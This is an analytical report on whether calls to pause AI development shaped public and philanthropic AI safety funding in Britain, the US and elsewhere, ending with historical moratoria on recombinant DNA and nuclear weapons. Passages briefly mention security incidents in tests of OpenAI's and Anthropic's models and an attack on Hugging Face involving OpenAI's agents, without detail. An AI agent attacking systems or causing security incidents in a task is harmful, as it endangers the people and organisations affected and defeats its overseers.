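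In April, however, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* had said the taskforce would invest the money in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement". Sunak talked about growing the economy and improving healthcare and security. Donelan did stress safety and reliability, because the public and businesses would need to trust the models before adopting them. If the demand to stop training stronger models had persuaded the government, it would probably not have responded by funding a national capability in them.

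The UK government announced the taskforce in a defence and foreign policy review published nine days before the letter. The review mentioned ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard, and gave the taskforce the job of advancing "UK sovereign capability in foundation models". Two days after the review, the Budget set aside about £900 million for computing power. Ministers had therefore decided to spend heavily on AI a week before the letter was published.

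The review did not specify a budget for the taskforce, which weakens the case against crediting the letter with the funding. Ministers may have settled on £100 million after 22 March, and alarm about AI that spring could have increased the amount. But a taskforce that reported directly to the prime minister was likely to get some budget.

The idea of building a national capability is older still. The AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the government, sent ministers a memo about it in December 2022. *The UK foundation models opportunity* (Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues, 2023) followed up the memo and listed seven things such a capability should do. The first was to provide a "proving ground" for testing what models can do and where they fail. So even the safety testing that the taskforce later became known for had a source other than the letter. Marc Warner, who runs the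 AI company Faculty, worked on the follow-up, and the government quoted him welcoming the £100 million.

The Cabinet discussed AI in the week before the announcement. The government's summary of that meeting mentions AI's potential, public confidence and the need for regulation that does not prevent innovation. Cabinet minutes normally stay closed for 20 years, but the Treasury's approval of the £100 million might settle the matter sooner, because it would show when officials first asked for the money and what reason they gave.

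The Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter, did not credit it with the £100 million either. In September 2023, the institute listed developments since the letter and left out the money, although it discussed the coming British summit on the same page. If it had thought the letter was responsible, it would probably have mentioned the largest sum on offer to show results.

The letter more plausibly influenced the taskforce's shift toward safety research between April and June. That shift brought no new money, since the UK government said in June that the £100 million dated from April. By then Sunak was saying that the taskforce would be about safety, according to *UK PM*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

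The letter calling for a pause could therefore have led the government to move tens of millions of pounds into safety research without raising public spending. But the extinction statement and Sunak's meeting with AI company heads also came before the June announcement, so the letter was at most one of several causes.

### Britain's later spending

In February 2025, the government renamed the taskforce's successor the AI Security Institute. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, described its work as part of a plan for growth. He said that none of the promised prosperity was possible unless Britain could reduce the risks of AI, and he emphasized national security and crime.

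The institute's next large settlement came in the June 2025 Spending Review. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that it received £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The £2 billion covers 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to Wired-Gov's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), so the institute gets an average of £60 million a year. The settlement came more than two years after the letter and four months before the superintelligence statement. Ministers tied the money to a plan for expanding AI, and no well-known call for a pause was recent enough to be a likely trigger.

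The same £240 million appears in the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, a later breakdown of research budgets, so adding up the press releases would give £480 million by counting it twice.

That budget pays for testing companies' models as well as for research. The institute's research grants are much smaller:

- The Alignment Project funds research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people give them. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's answer to Parliament on 5 March, describes it as a consortium distributing up to £27 million. Its partners include companies and foundations, so only part of that is public money.
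- The Challenge Fund of 2025 offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for 25 projects of the maximum size. It covers the misuse of AI and the protection of critical systems from failure.

The Alignment Project is the closer of the two to the 2023 letter's concerns. Narayan justified it by saying that many experts take seriously the possibility of losing control of advanced AI. The letter may have helped make that worry respectable in government, but the extinction statement and three years of published research could have too.

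In 2024, ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a program to look for mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely. ARIA's program directors largely choose which subjects it funds, so a minister who read the letter calling for a pause would have had little say in the program.

### Smaller budgets in the United States, Canada and the EU

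The American counterpart of the British institute is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in March 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it and told it to focus on demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on assessing foreign AI systems.

Congress again capped the center's funding at $10 million for fiscal 2026. The explanatory statement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, also reserves at least $55 million for NIST's research and measurement work on AI in general. Congress therefore protected the general work better than the center, which has no guaranteed minimum. President Trump signed the act on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American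 Strength* (2026). That was more than four months before Anthropic asked for an option to pause.

The British institute's £60 million a year is about $80 million at the October 2026 exchange rate, or eight times the American center's maximum funding. The earliest prominent calls for a pause came mostly from American campaigners and were about American companies, so a country's safety budget does not seem to depend much on how strongly people there call for a pause.

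In April 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its own AI safety institute, as part of a C$2.4 billion package mostly for computing power. In 2025, the European Commission's AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing dangerous abilities in general-purpose models. The office needs these assessments to enforce the AI Act, so the contracts fund regulation more than research. Legislators had proposed rules for general-purpose models before the pause letter.

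### Budgets since the calls of 2026

Only Britain has made a large new commitment since the calls of summer 2026. On 24 October, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute. If that covers the same four years as the institute's existing £240 million, its average budget will rise from £60 million to £90 million a year.

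The announcement came three months after the AI company employees' statement and six weeks after Amodei's first essay. But the Treasury said it wanted infrastructure, public services and businesses to withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, linked the package to security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which it said had pressured governments to act.

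What the money will buy supports that explanation. The package listed four security items:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Center for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |

Of this £415 million, 71% is for defence against pathogens and cyberattacks. The employees had asked for tools to slow AI research or verify that a rival had slowed down. None of the items is specifically for such tools, although the institute could spend some of its share on them. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the whole package at around £600 million. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered the biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits for using their models, but this isn't public money.

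The calls of 2026 plausibly helped the institute get its £120 million. Ministers had heard the industry's own leaders describe the danger, and they could fund the institute quickly because it already existed. But the incidents alone would have been reason enough, and the calls are a poor explanation for the much larger sum that went to biological and cyber defence.

In the United States, funding has been proposed, but Congress has not appropriated any. Congress first authorizes a program, which permits a level of funding, and then appropriates the money. On 25 June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for the NIST center from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called this amount "insufficient". He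 proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

Obernolte wanted more money for the center because he thought it would have too many responsibilities for its budget. The committee met three weeks after Anthropic's paper and a month before the employees' statement, so the statement can't explain his proposal. On 2 June, Trump ordered agencies to develop a test for frontier models, which is a more plausible explanation for Obernolte's concern about workload than a call for a pause.

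Congress had still not finished the fiscal 2027 appropriations in early December. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its drafts on 12 November, after the midterms and most of the year's calls. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and $8.8 billion for the NSF but no figure for the AI center. The House version has $725 million for NIST's research programs, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The final text could still include an increase for the center. If it does, the committee's papers should show whether members were thinking of Obernolte's workload argument, the Hugging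 Face attack or the calls to slow down.

Australia also has only a proposal. In April 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney asked for up to A$100 million a year for the country's AI Safety Institute, which she pointed out was tiny next to a federal budget of A$735 billion (Chaney (2026), in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*). She argued partly on commercial grounds, saying Australia could lead a new safety industry. Her proposal came before the year's best-known calls for a pause.

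### Compared with public spending to advance AI

The fairest way to compare government funding for AI safety research and AI development is to use figures from the same government and the same round of funding decisions. This avoids comparing a one-year budget with a ten-year plan, or a legislated sum with a pledge.

| Round of decisions | Safety body | Other AI money | Safety money per 100 of other AI money |
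|---|---|---|---|
| UK, spring 2023 | £100 million | About £900 million for computing | 11 |
| Canada, April 2024 | C$50 million | C$2.35 billion, rest of the package | 2 |
| UK, June 2025 | £240 million | £1.76 billion, rest of the AI plan | 14 |

The British figure for 2023 overstates safety funding, because the £100 million was at first largely for development too. The figure for 2025 leaves out up to £750 million for a supercomputer. With that included, safety received about £10 for every £100 of other AI funding.

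Adding the 2023 and 2025 rows together would count a large supercomputer in Edinburgh twice. Both rows include it because a new government shelved the project in 2024 and then revived it in 2025.

Government spending on computing power is also hard to classify. The House science committee voted 29 to 0 in June 2026 for a bill to make permanent a shared computing resource for American researchers, and Obernolte said it would help them develop "safe and trustworthy AI". Safety researchers need computing power and could use the resource if they got time on it, but a physicist or a start-up could use the same machines to make more capable models. Counting the whole resource as safety funding would greatly overstate government support for safety research.

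Britain's package of October 2026 seems to reverse the usual ratio, since the institute's £120 million is twice the extra £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. But earlier that year the government had also committed to a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chips, according to a minister quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* offered almost as much as the institute gained, though one part of the competition is for testing the security of AI agents.

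No pair of U.S. figures is as closely comparable. In *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, Kovac (2026) reported a $5 billion White House pledge in July, which is 500 times the NIST center's annual ceiling. The pledge is for using AI across science, and the White House made it while expecting total federal research funding to fall in 2027. The public share of the NSF's older safety program averaged $7.5 million a year, less than 0.1% of the agency's budget of roughly $8 billion.

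## Philanthropic and company money for safety research

Private funding for AI safety grew from roughly $40 million in 2019 to roughly $500 million in 2025, and it could pass $1.5 billion in 2026. Most of the recent growth has come through funders who were already worried about AI before the 2023 letter. These funders attribute the growth to faster AI progress and to the wealth expected from shares in AI companies. Calls for a pause may have influenced some of them, but the records fit other explanations better.

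### The funding record

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, who signed the 2023 letter. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, so most of the money counted in its totals is theirs.

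The table is in millions of dollars.

| Year | Coefficient Giving | SFF | Other large sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 40 | – | – |
| 2020 | – | 5 | – |
| 2021 | 82 | 19 | – |
| 2022 | – | 18 | FTX Future Fund, about 32 |
| 2023 | 46 | 42 | – |
| 2024 | 168, on a new count | 24 | Longview, about 30 |
| 2025 | 351 | 35 | Longview, over 60 |
| 2026 | Over 1,000 expected | 20–40 planned | Longview, about 177 by June; OpenAI Foundation, over 130 in preparation |

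Coefficient's figures up to 2023 come mainly from its public grants database. Those from 2024 on come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and cover money committed to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training people and starting organizations. For 2024, the database shows about $28 million for technical safety, the foundation earlier gave a figure of about $50 million, and the new count is $168 million. The new count for 2024 is more than three times the old figure for 2023, but the change in counting probably accounts for much of that increase in the year after the letter.

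Money committed in one year may also be paid out over several. In 2026 Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and another $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. The two grants add about $138 million to the commitments, but if the foundation pays them out evenly, the recipients will get a combined $58 million or so a year for the first two years.

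SFF's column includes some grants for other causes. In 2023, about $30 million of its $42 million went to AI safety. Funders also give to one another, so adding up their totals counts some dollars twice. In 2022, for example, Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the income of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to researchers. The table leaves out about $268 million that investors have put into five AI safety and security start-ups, because investors expect a return.

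### How much growth is there to explain?

Suppose safety funding rises from 100 to 250 in the three years after a call for a pause. If it had simply kept growing at an earlier rate of 25% a year, it would have reached about 195 anyway, leaving a difference of 55 due to the call and all other new influences combined. At an earlier rate of 35%, it would have reached about 246, leaving a difference of only 4. A disagreement of ten percentage points about the earlier growth rate can therefore reduce a large possible effect to almost none.

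The real trend is much less certain than the one in the example. Open Philanthropy's safety funding grew by about 43% a year from 2019 to 2021, but by less than 4% a year from 2019 to 2023. At 43% a year, funding in the example would have reached 292 without the call, so the call would seem to have reduced it. At 4% a year, the trend would leave nearly 140 of the funding unexplained.

Annual totals vary this much partly because a few large grants dominate them. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $11 million to a research center at Berkeley for five years of work, and all of it counts toward the 2021 total. In 2017, a single $30 million grant to OpenAI made up most of the year's technical safety funding.

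The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX also makes the starting point uncertain. Its founders set up the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 with a pledge of about $160 million, and the fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety by August. FTX went bankrupt in November, four months before the pause letter, and some recipients had to return their grants, so funding in early 2023 was lower than it would otherwise have been. If the 100 in the example was a temporary dip from a normal level of 120, growth of 25% a year from 120 would reach 234, leaving only 16 to explain.

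SFF's grants more than doubled in 2023, from $18 million to $42 million, but the letter may not have caused the increase. Tallinn had been funding this work for years, and his concern about AI could explain both his signature and his grants. He may also have been replacing some of the money that FTX had promised. SFF's total fell by 43% the following year.

### Did the calls of 2026 raise Coefficient's budget?

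Coefficient's AI commitments more than doubled in 2025. At the same growth rate, they would reach about $730 million in 2026, which is about $270 million less than the expected $1 billion.

The calls of 2026 came too late to explain the plan to spend about $1 billion on AI grants that year. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring post that Coefficient staff published in May, already gave that figure as the expected total from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The first main call that year, Anthropic's, came in June. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 came early enough to have had some influence on the plan, but so did a great deal of progress in AI.

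The calls could still have affected the timing. In August, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. August was the first full month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and the employees asked for tools to slow AI research. Coefficient can now respond that quickly. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. But Coefficient's president, Emily Oehlsen, credits much of the new speed to a project staff carried out in the spring. The August commitments also brought the foundation closer to a total it had expected since May.

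Oehlsen gives two main reasons for spending more. First, she and many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did before. Her reasons are rapid progress, AI agents that write code, the revenue of AI companies and her daily use of AI. Second, a wave of new donors may be coming, and research groups need time to hire and plan before they can use the money well. She doesn't mention any call for a pause.

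Her silence is weak evidence, because Coefficient has some reason to keep its distance from pause campaigns. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, notes that the foundation's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have made it a target for people in the industry who think safety fears are overstated. Crediting campaigners would give those critics more to attack. Still, the hiring post gives much the same reasons as Oehlsen, and it was written to persuade people who already worried about AI, so there was less need to be careful.

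### Growth in other causes

Coefficient has been giving more to nearly every cause, which makes the calls for a pause a less plausible explanation for the increase in its AI grants than if only those grants had grown. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, up more than 50%, and Smith reports that it was on track for $2 billion in 2026. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that the charity evaluator made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient's $1 billion commitment supports that expansion, which calls to pause AI don't explain because GiveWell funds unrelated work such as distributing mosquito nets.

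Part of the general increase comes from the founders' decision to give away their own money faster. In a piece published by Stanford PACS (2026), a university center that studies philanthropy, Tuna writes that she and Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate", meaning they are giving fast enough to use up their fortune eventually. Donors who decide to do this will give more each year even if their priorities stay the same.

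AI has nevertheless grown faster than the rest of Coefficient's giving, from about a quarter of the total in 2024 to about a third in 2025 and about half of what it expected to give in 2026. Something specific to AI must explain that shift. Rapid progress in AI and expectations that transformative AI will arrive sooner are enough to explain it, though the calls for a pause may have contributed. Biosecurity grants also grew quickly, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by the time Oehlsen wrote. No one has led a comparable campaign for a pause in biology, but AI is part of the reason people worry about engineered pandemics, so biosecurity is a weaker comparison than GiveWell.

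### Old funders and new donors

Around four-fifths of the increase in safety funding expected between 2025 and 2026 comes through three funders that existed before the letter: Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that planned to give up to $100 million in 2026. If calls for a pause had brought new people into the field, new funders would probably account for a larger share of the growth. The largest new funder is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and whose money came from the company's success.

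*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) shows the same pattern from a recipient's side. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, received over $30 million in commitments in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. Its principal supporters were Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences, CSET and a fund created by AI companies. The list is less diverse than it looks, because Open Philanthropy paid to found CSET in 2019. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, is closer to a newcomer. It launched a $10 million program on the science of AI safety, though its wider AI funding is aimed more at speeding up the technology.

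A count of funders can miss new donors, because someone who became worried in 2023 might give through Longview or Coefficient instead of starting a foundation. In 2025, Coefficient directed over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, across all its causes. According to the May hiring post, the foundation also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some able to give billions. Asking these donors when and why they became interested in AI safety would test the calls' effect better than any total. If many of them named the 2023 letter, it could have had a large effect on funding, even though the money arrived two or three years later.

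### Money from AI companies' success

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to sell shares to the public. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that these sales would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Giving away 10% of that a year would amount to nearly $40 billion, which Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, compared to four or five Gates Foundations. The estimate covers all causes and depends on the sales going well and the new owners giving generously.

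Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Redwood, for example, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025 and helped to investigate OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face. That grant came from a foundation built mainly on Facebook money, so Stan's argument applies more to the next wave of funding than to money already spent.

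If she is right, a successful call for a pause could reduce safety funding, because a moratorium that lowered the value of Anthropic's shares would leave employees who planned to fund safety research with less to give. Governments might replace the lost money, but the budgets they have set so far are much smaller than the sums donors expect to give.

Some employees who signed the July statement probably own shares they intend to give away, so a rise in donations afterward wouldn't show that the statement caused it.

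### What companies promised in 2023

AI companies made three well-known promises to fund safety research in the nine months after the letter:

- In July, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to Superalignment, a team working on how to control AI smarter than people.
- On 25 October, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, mainly for ways to test models.
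- On 14 December, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for academics, students and nonprofits doing technical safety research.

OpenAI did not keep the first promise as announced. It disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into the planned four years, after the team's two leaders left. It had not said what the promised computing power was worth, so outsiders can't calculate the value of what the team received or didn't receive.

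The Forum's fund took more than two years to award about nine-tenths of the $10 million originally promised. It awarded about $4 million in November 2024 and $5.2 million in December 2025. FAR.AI's list of supporters confirms that some of this money reached independent researchers. No comparable tally seems to exist for OpenAI's $10 million in grants.

The companies announced these funds while governments were paying close attention to the industry. The Forum announced its fund a week before the Bletchley summit, when its members had good reason to look responsible. If the letter helped bring about the summit, it may have contributed indirectly to the fund. But the heads of three leading companies had also signed the extinction statement in May, which would have made it awkward for them to offer no money for safety research.

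OpenAI gave more on 19 February 2026, when it announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, the British government's consortium, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says it wants a diverse group of independent researchers because nobody can predict exactly how AI will develop. It made the grant before that year's best-known calls for a pause. The grant and the two cash promises of 2023 total about $27.5 million, less than a tenth of what Coefficient committed in 2025 alone.

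The OpenAI Foundation gives on a larger scale, though only part of its giving is for safety research. In its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), the foundation promises at least $1 billion over the next year for health, jobs, "AI resilience" and other programs. Its first grants, made in December 2025, gave $40.5 million to 208 community organizations, none of it for safety research. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the resilience program, describes more than $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalizing. The program covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of AI models. He justifies it by comparing AI to fire and electricity, which became safer once societies built fire departments and wrote electrical codes, and argues that AI leaves much less time to do the same.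 On this view, society should respond to rapid progress by building safeguards faster, whereas supporters of a pause would also slow the technology down.

Companies probably spend more on their own safety teams than on outside grants, but they seldom publish the figures. By a rough estimate, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, together spent about $32 million a year on their safety teams around 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate is the likely number of safety researchers multiplied by twice their typical salary. The team sizes are guesses, and doubling the salaries allows little for computing power, so the true cost could have been much higher. Without annual figures, nobody can tell whether the companies spent more after the letter.

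### Research and money on different schedules

A simple test would look for an increase in funding in the year after a call. But research activity and grants often move years apart. A keyword count of AI safety preprints, which includes each paper only once, goes as follows:

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |

The number of papers doubled in 2023, when Open Philanthropy's recorded AI safety grants were well below their 2021 level, so the growth evidently did not depend on a rise in those grants. ChatGPT gave researchers a widely used system to study and made the subject more attractive, and the letter may have encouraged some of them. The count depends on papers using particular phrases, so some of the growth could come from researchers relabelling work they were already doing.

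The gap between published research and recorded grants is especially wide in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, but grants labelled specifically for interpretability add up to only about $1 million. Interpretability has produced about 37 times as many papers per dollar of funding as the field's average. This figure exaggerates the gap, because companies such as Anthropic pay for their own interpretability research and foundations often support laboratories without specifying a subject. Even so, the gap shows that a call to pause could inspire a lot of research without its effect appearing in grant records, or could lead to grants only several years later.

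### Has money moved toward policy and campaigning?

Calls for a pause might also change what donors fund without changing how much they give. A donor convinced that safety research can't keep up with AI might switch from funding experiments to funding policy work.

Recorded grants for AI policy and governance grew from $3.6 million in 2021 to $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023, with the fastest growth in 2022, before the letter. In 2019, Open Philanthropy had already committed $55 million over five years to CSET, more than the recorded governance grants of 2020 through 2023 combined. So donors were funding policy work on a large scale well before anyone campaigned for a pause.

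One well-known research group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, switched from technical research to communications and policy in 2024, after more than a decade of work on the mathematics of safe AI. Its budget had been around $7.5 million a year, so the switch may have moved more money out of research than any pause campaign has raised from small donors. The switch came a year after the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but the institute probably didn't learn of the danger from the letter, since it was among the first organizations to warn about superintelligence.

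Some funders now support work that a pause would need. In May 2026, Coefficient's grantmakers wrote that they wanted to start new projects on "agreement verification technology", which would help rivals check that each was keeping a promise. A month later, Anthropic said that verification was essential to a credible pause. Tallinn's priorities for SFF go further, and include speed limits, off-switches and certification of data centers. His grants are consistent with his public support for the 2023 letter, but they don't show that the letter changed anybody else's giving.

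### Do pause campaigns take money from research?

PauseAI has raised too little to have taken much money from safety research, even if every dollar would otherwise have gone there. It has spent about $600,000 since 2023, about a sixtieth of the grant Redwood received in November 2025. PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leadership, so its spending would be additional.

Da Rui and Fournes say they could use about $3.5 million a year to hire more organizers, run paid advertising and expand support for local groups roughly tenfold. That is about 0.3% of what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. PauseAI's money was due to run out in October 2026, so it can have received little of that year's record funding.

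The Future of Life Institute, a much bigger organization, received a cryptocurrency donation worth about $665 million in 2021. It pays for research as well as campaigning, including fellowships for doctoral students, and its recorded grants total about $39 million. How the institute divides its money between campaigning and research could make a real difference to researchers, given the size of that donation. But the donation came two years before the institute published its letter calling for a pause, so the call can't have diverted that money from other safety groups.

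The largest funder, Coefficient, also has a greater shortage of grantmakers than of money. According to the May hiring post, a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that person the money would usually sit in an account for another year. If so, researchers could lose more funding from a campaign that takes up a grantmaker's time than from one that takes $1 million from a large donor, which may not reduce their funding at all that year.

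The post was a job advertisement, so its authors had a reason to make the work sound important. A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for SFF doubted that money had to go unspent, and named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million. A member of Coefficient's staff replied that some groups wanted to reduce their dependence on the foundation, some could spend more but not well enough to meet its standards, and others were waiting for someone to review them. Groups seeking less dependence would have good reason to mind if a campaign attracted their other donors, because money from outside Coefficient is scarcer.

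Campaigns could also draw people away from research. Maxime Fournes had worked in deep learning for about ten years before campaigning full-time without pay for two years, and he might have done safety research instead. Some other volunteers could not have done such research. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, a maths teacher, wrote that he had no technical skills and no money to give, and that contacting politicians was the most useful thing he could do.

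## What moratorium calls achieved in other technologies

Scientists and campaigners called for moratoria on other technologies decades before anyone called for a pause in AI, so historians have had time to study their effects. In one of the five best-known cases, scientists halted their own work, and in two, governments stopped funding or approvals. In the other two, no government adopted the moratorium that campaigners wanted.

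### Recombinant DNA: scientists halt their own experiments

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, telephoned to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and then postponed the experiment.

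Three years later Berg led a committee that asked other scientists to pause too. At its only planning meeting, in April 1974, one member said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). In July the committee published a letter asking scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of work. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other spliced DNA from animal viruses into other viruses or into the small loops of DNA that bacteria carry. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee on the hazards, and called for an international conference early the next year.

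The signatories were giving up their own experiments in a field where being first mattered a great deal. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama who had not signed, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop work he had already begun. These sacrifices were better evidence of real worry than most signatures on the 2023 AI letter, because most of its signers had no frontier model to stop training.

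According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists "universally observed" the halt. That can only be true of open science, because the Soviet government was starting a secret biological weapons program that drew on the new genetics. The halt lasted only about seven months, and it did not stop people from preparing to profit from the research. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, midway through the halt (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

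### From Asilomar to the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists attended the conference in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast, and voted to resume most experiments under safeguards. Only four or five opposed the final statement. One was James Watson, who had helped write the letter asking for the halt and now wanted to end it without detailed restrictions. Fear of outside control seems to have helped the rest agree. The evening before the vote, lawyers had told them about their legal liability for accidents and suggested that the secretary of labor might set the rules. Fredrickson writes that the scientists then became more determined to unite.

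The new NIH committee met the day after the conference and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full guidelines followed in June 1976. They prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory to airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves. They also set three levels of biological containment, which meant using organisms unlikely to survive an escape. At the second level, no more than about one in 100 million bacteria was supposed to survive outside the laboratory.

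The link between the call for a moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the NIH guidelines is better documented than any link between a call to pause AI and a law. Talbot, an NIH official, writes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the agency formed its committee in response to the letter. The committee then started from what the scientists had agreed at Asilomar.

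Scientists would probably not have followed the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines for long out of goodwill alone. Fredrickson, the NIH's director when it issued them, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by 1976 the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". But the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its money from anyone who ignored the guidelines.

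The NIH could not force companies to follow its rules on recombinant DNA. Talbot counts 16 bills on the subject in Congress in 1977, none of which reached the floor of either chamber, and Fredrickson recalls that scientists lobbied hard against them. The NIH had to settle for voluntary compliance by industry. Even university researchers sometimes broke the rules under commercial pressure. Yi cites a breach at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene.

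In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on higher-containment recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, none of whom had known anything about the subject. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed.

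The 1974 letter also led to research on the risks, which the 2023 AI letter likewise called for. The NIH funded experiments to measure the hazards, despite a lawsuit to block one of them, and published a formal plan for the program in 1979. Talbot says the results helped justify relaxing the rules. By June 1977, experts had already concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. The NIH did not put looser guidelines into effect until January 1979, although Fredrickson thought the original ones had needed revision within six months.

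The scientists who called for the halt controlled the research, so they also had a large say in the rules. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the Asilomar conference an open letter asking it to continue the halt until the public had more of a voice, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. Yi summarizes later critics, who object that the conference treated the subject as a technical question of risk and ignored what commercial biotechnology would do to universities and society. An essay carried by the Center for Genetics and Society for the fiftieth anniversary calls Asilomar a "near-mythic" model of scientists governing themselves. Critics make much the same complaint about AI companies that propose their own safety rules.

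### The nuclear freeze and Reagan's arms control policy

The nuclear freeze movement was much larger than any campaign about AI. Randall Forsberg, an American defense researcher, proposed in December 1979 that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg and the peace groups that took up her idea did not build weapons, could not stop anyone else from building them, and gave up mostly their time.

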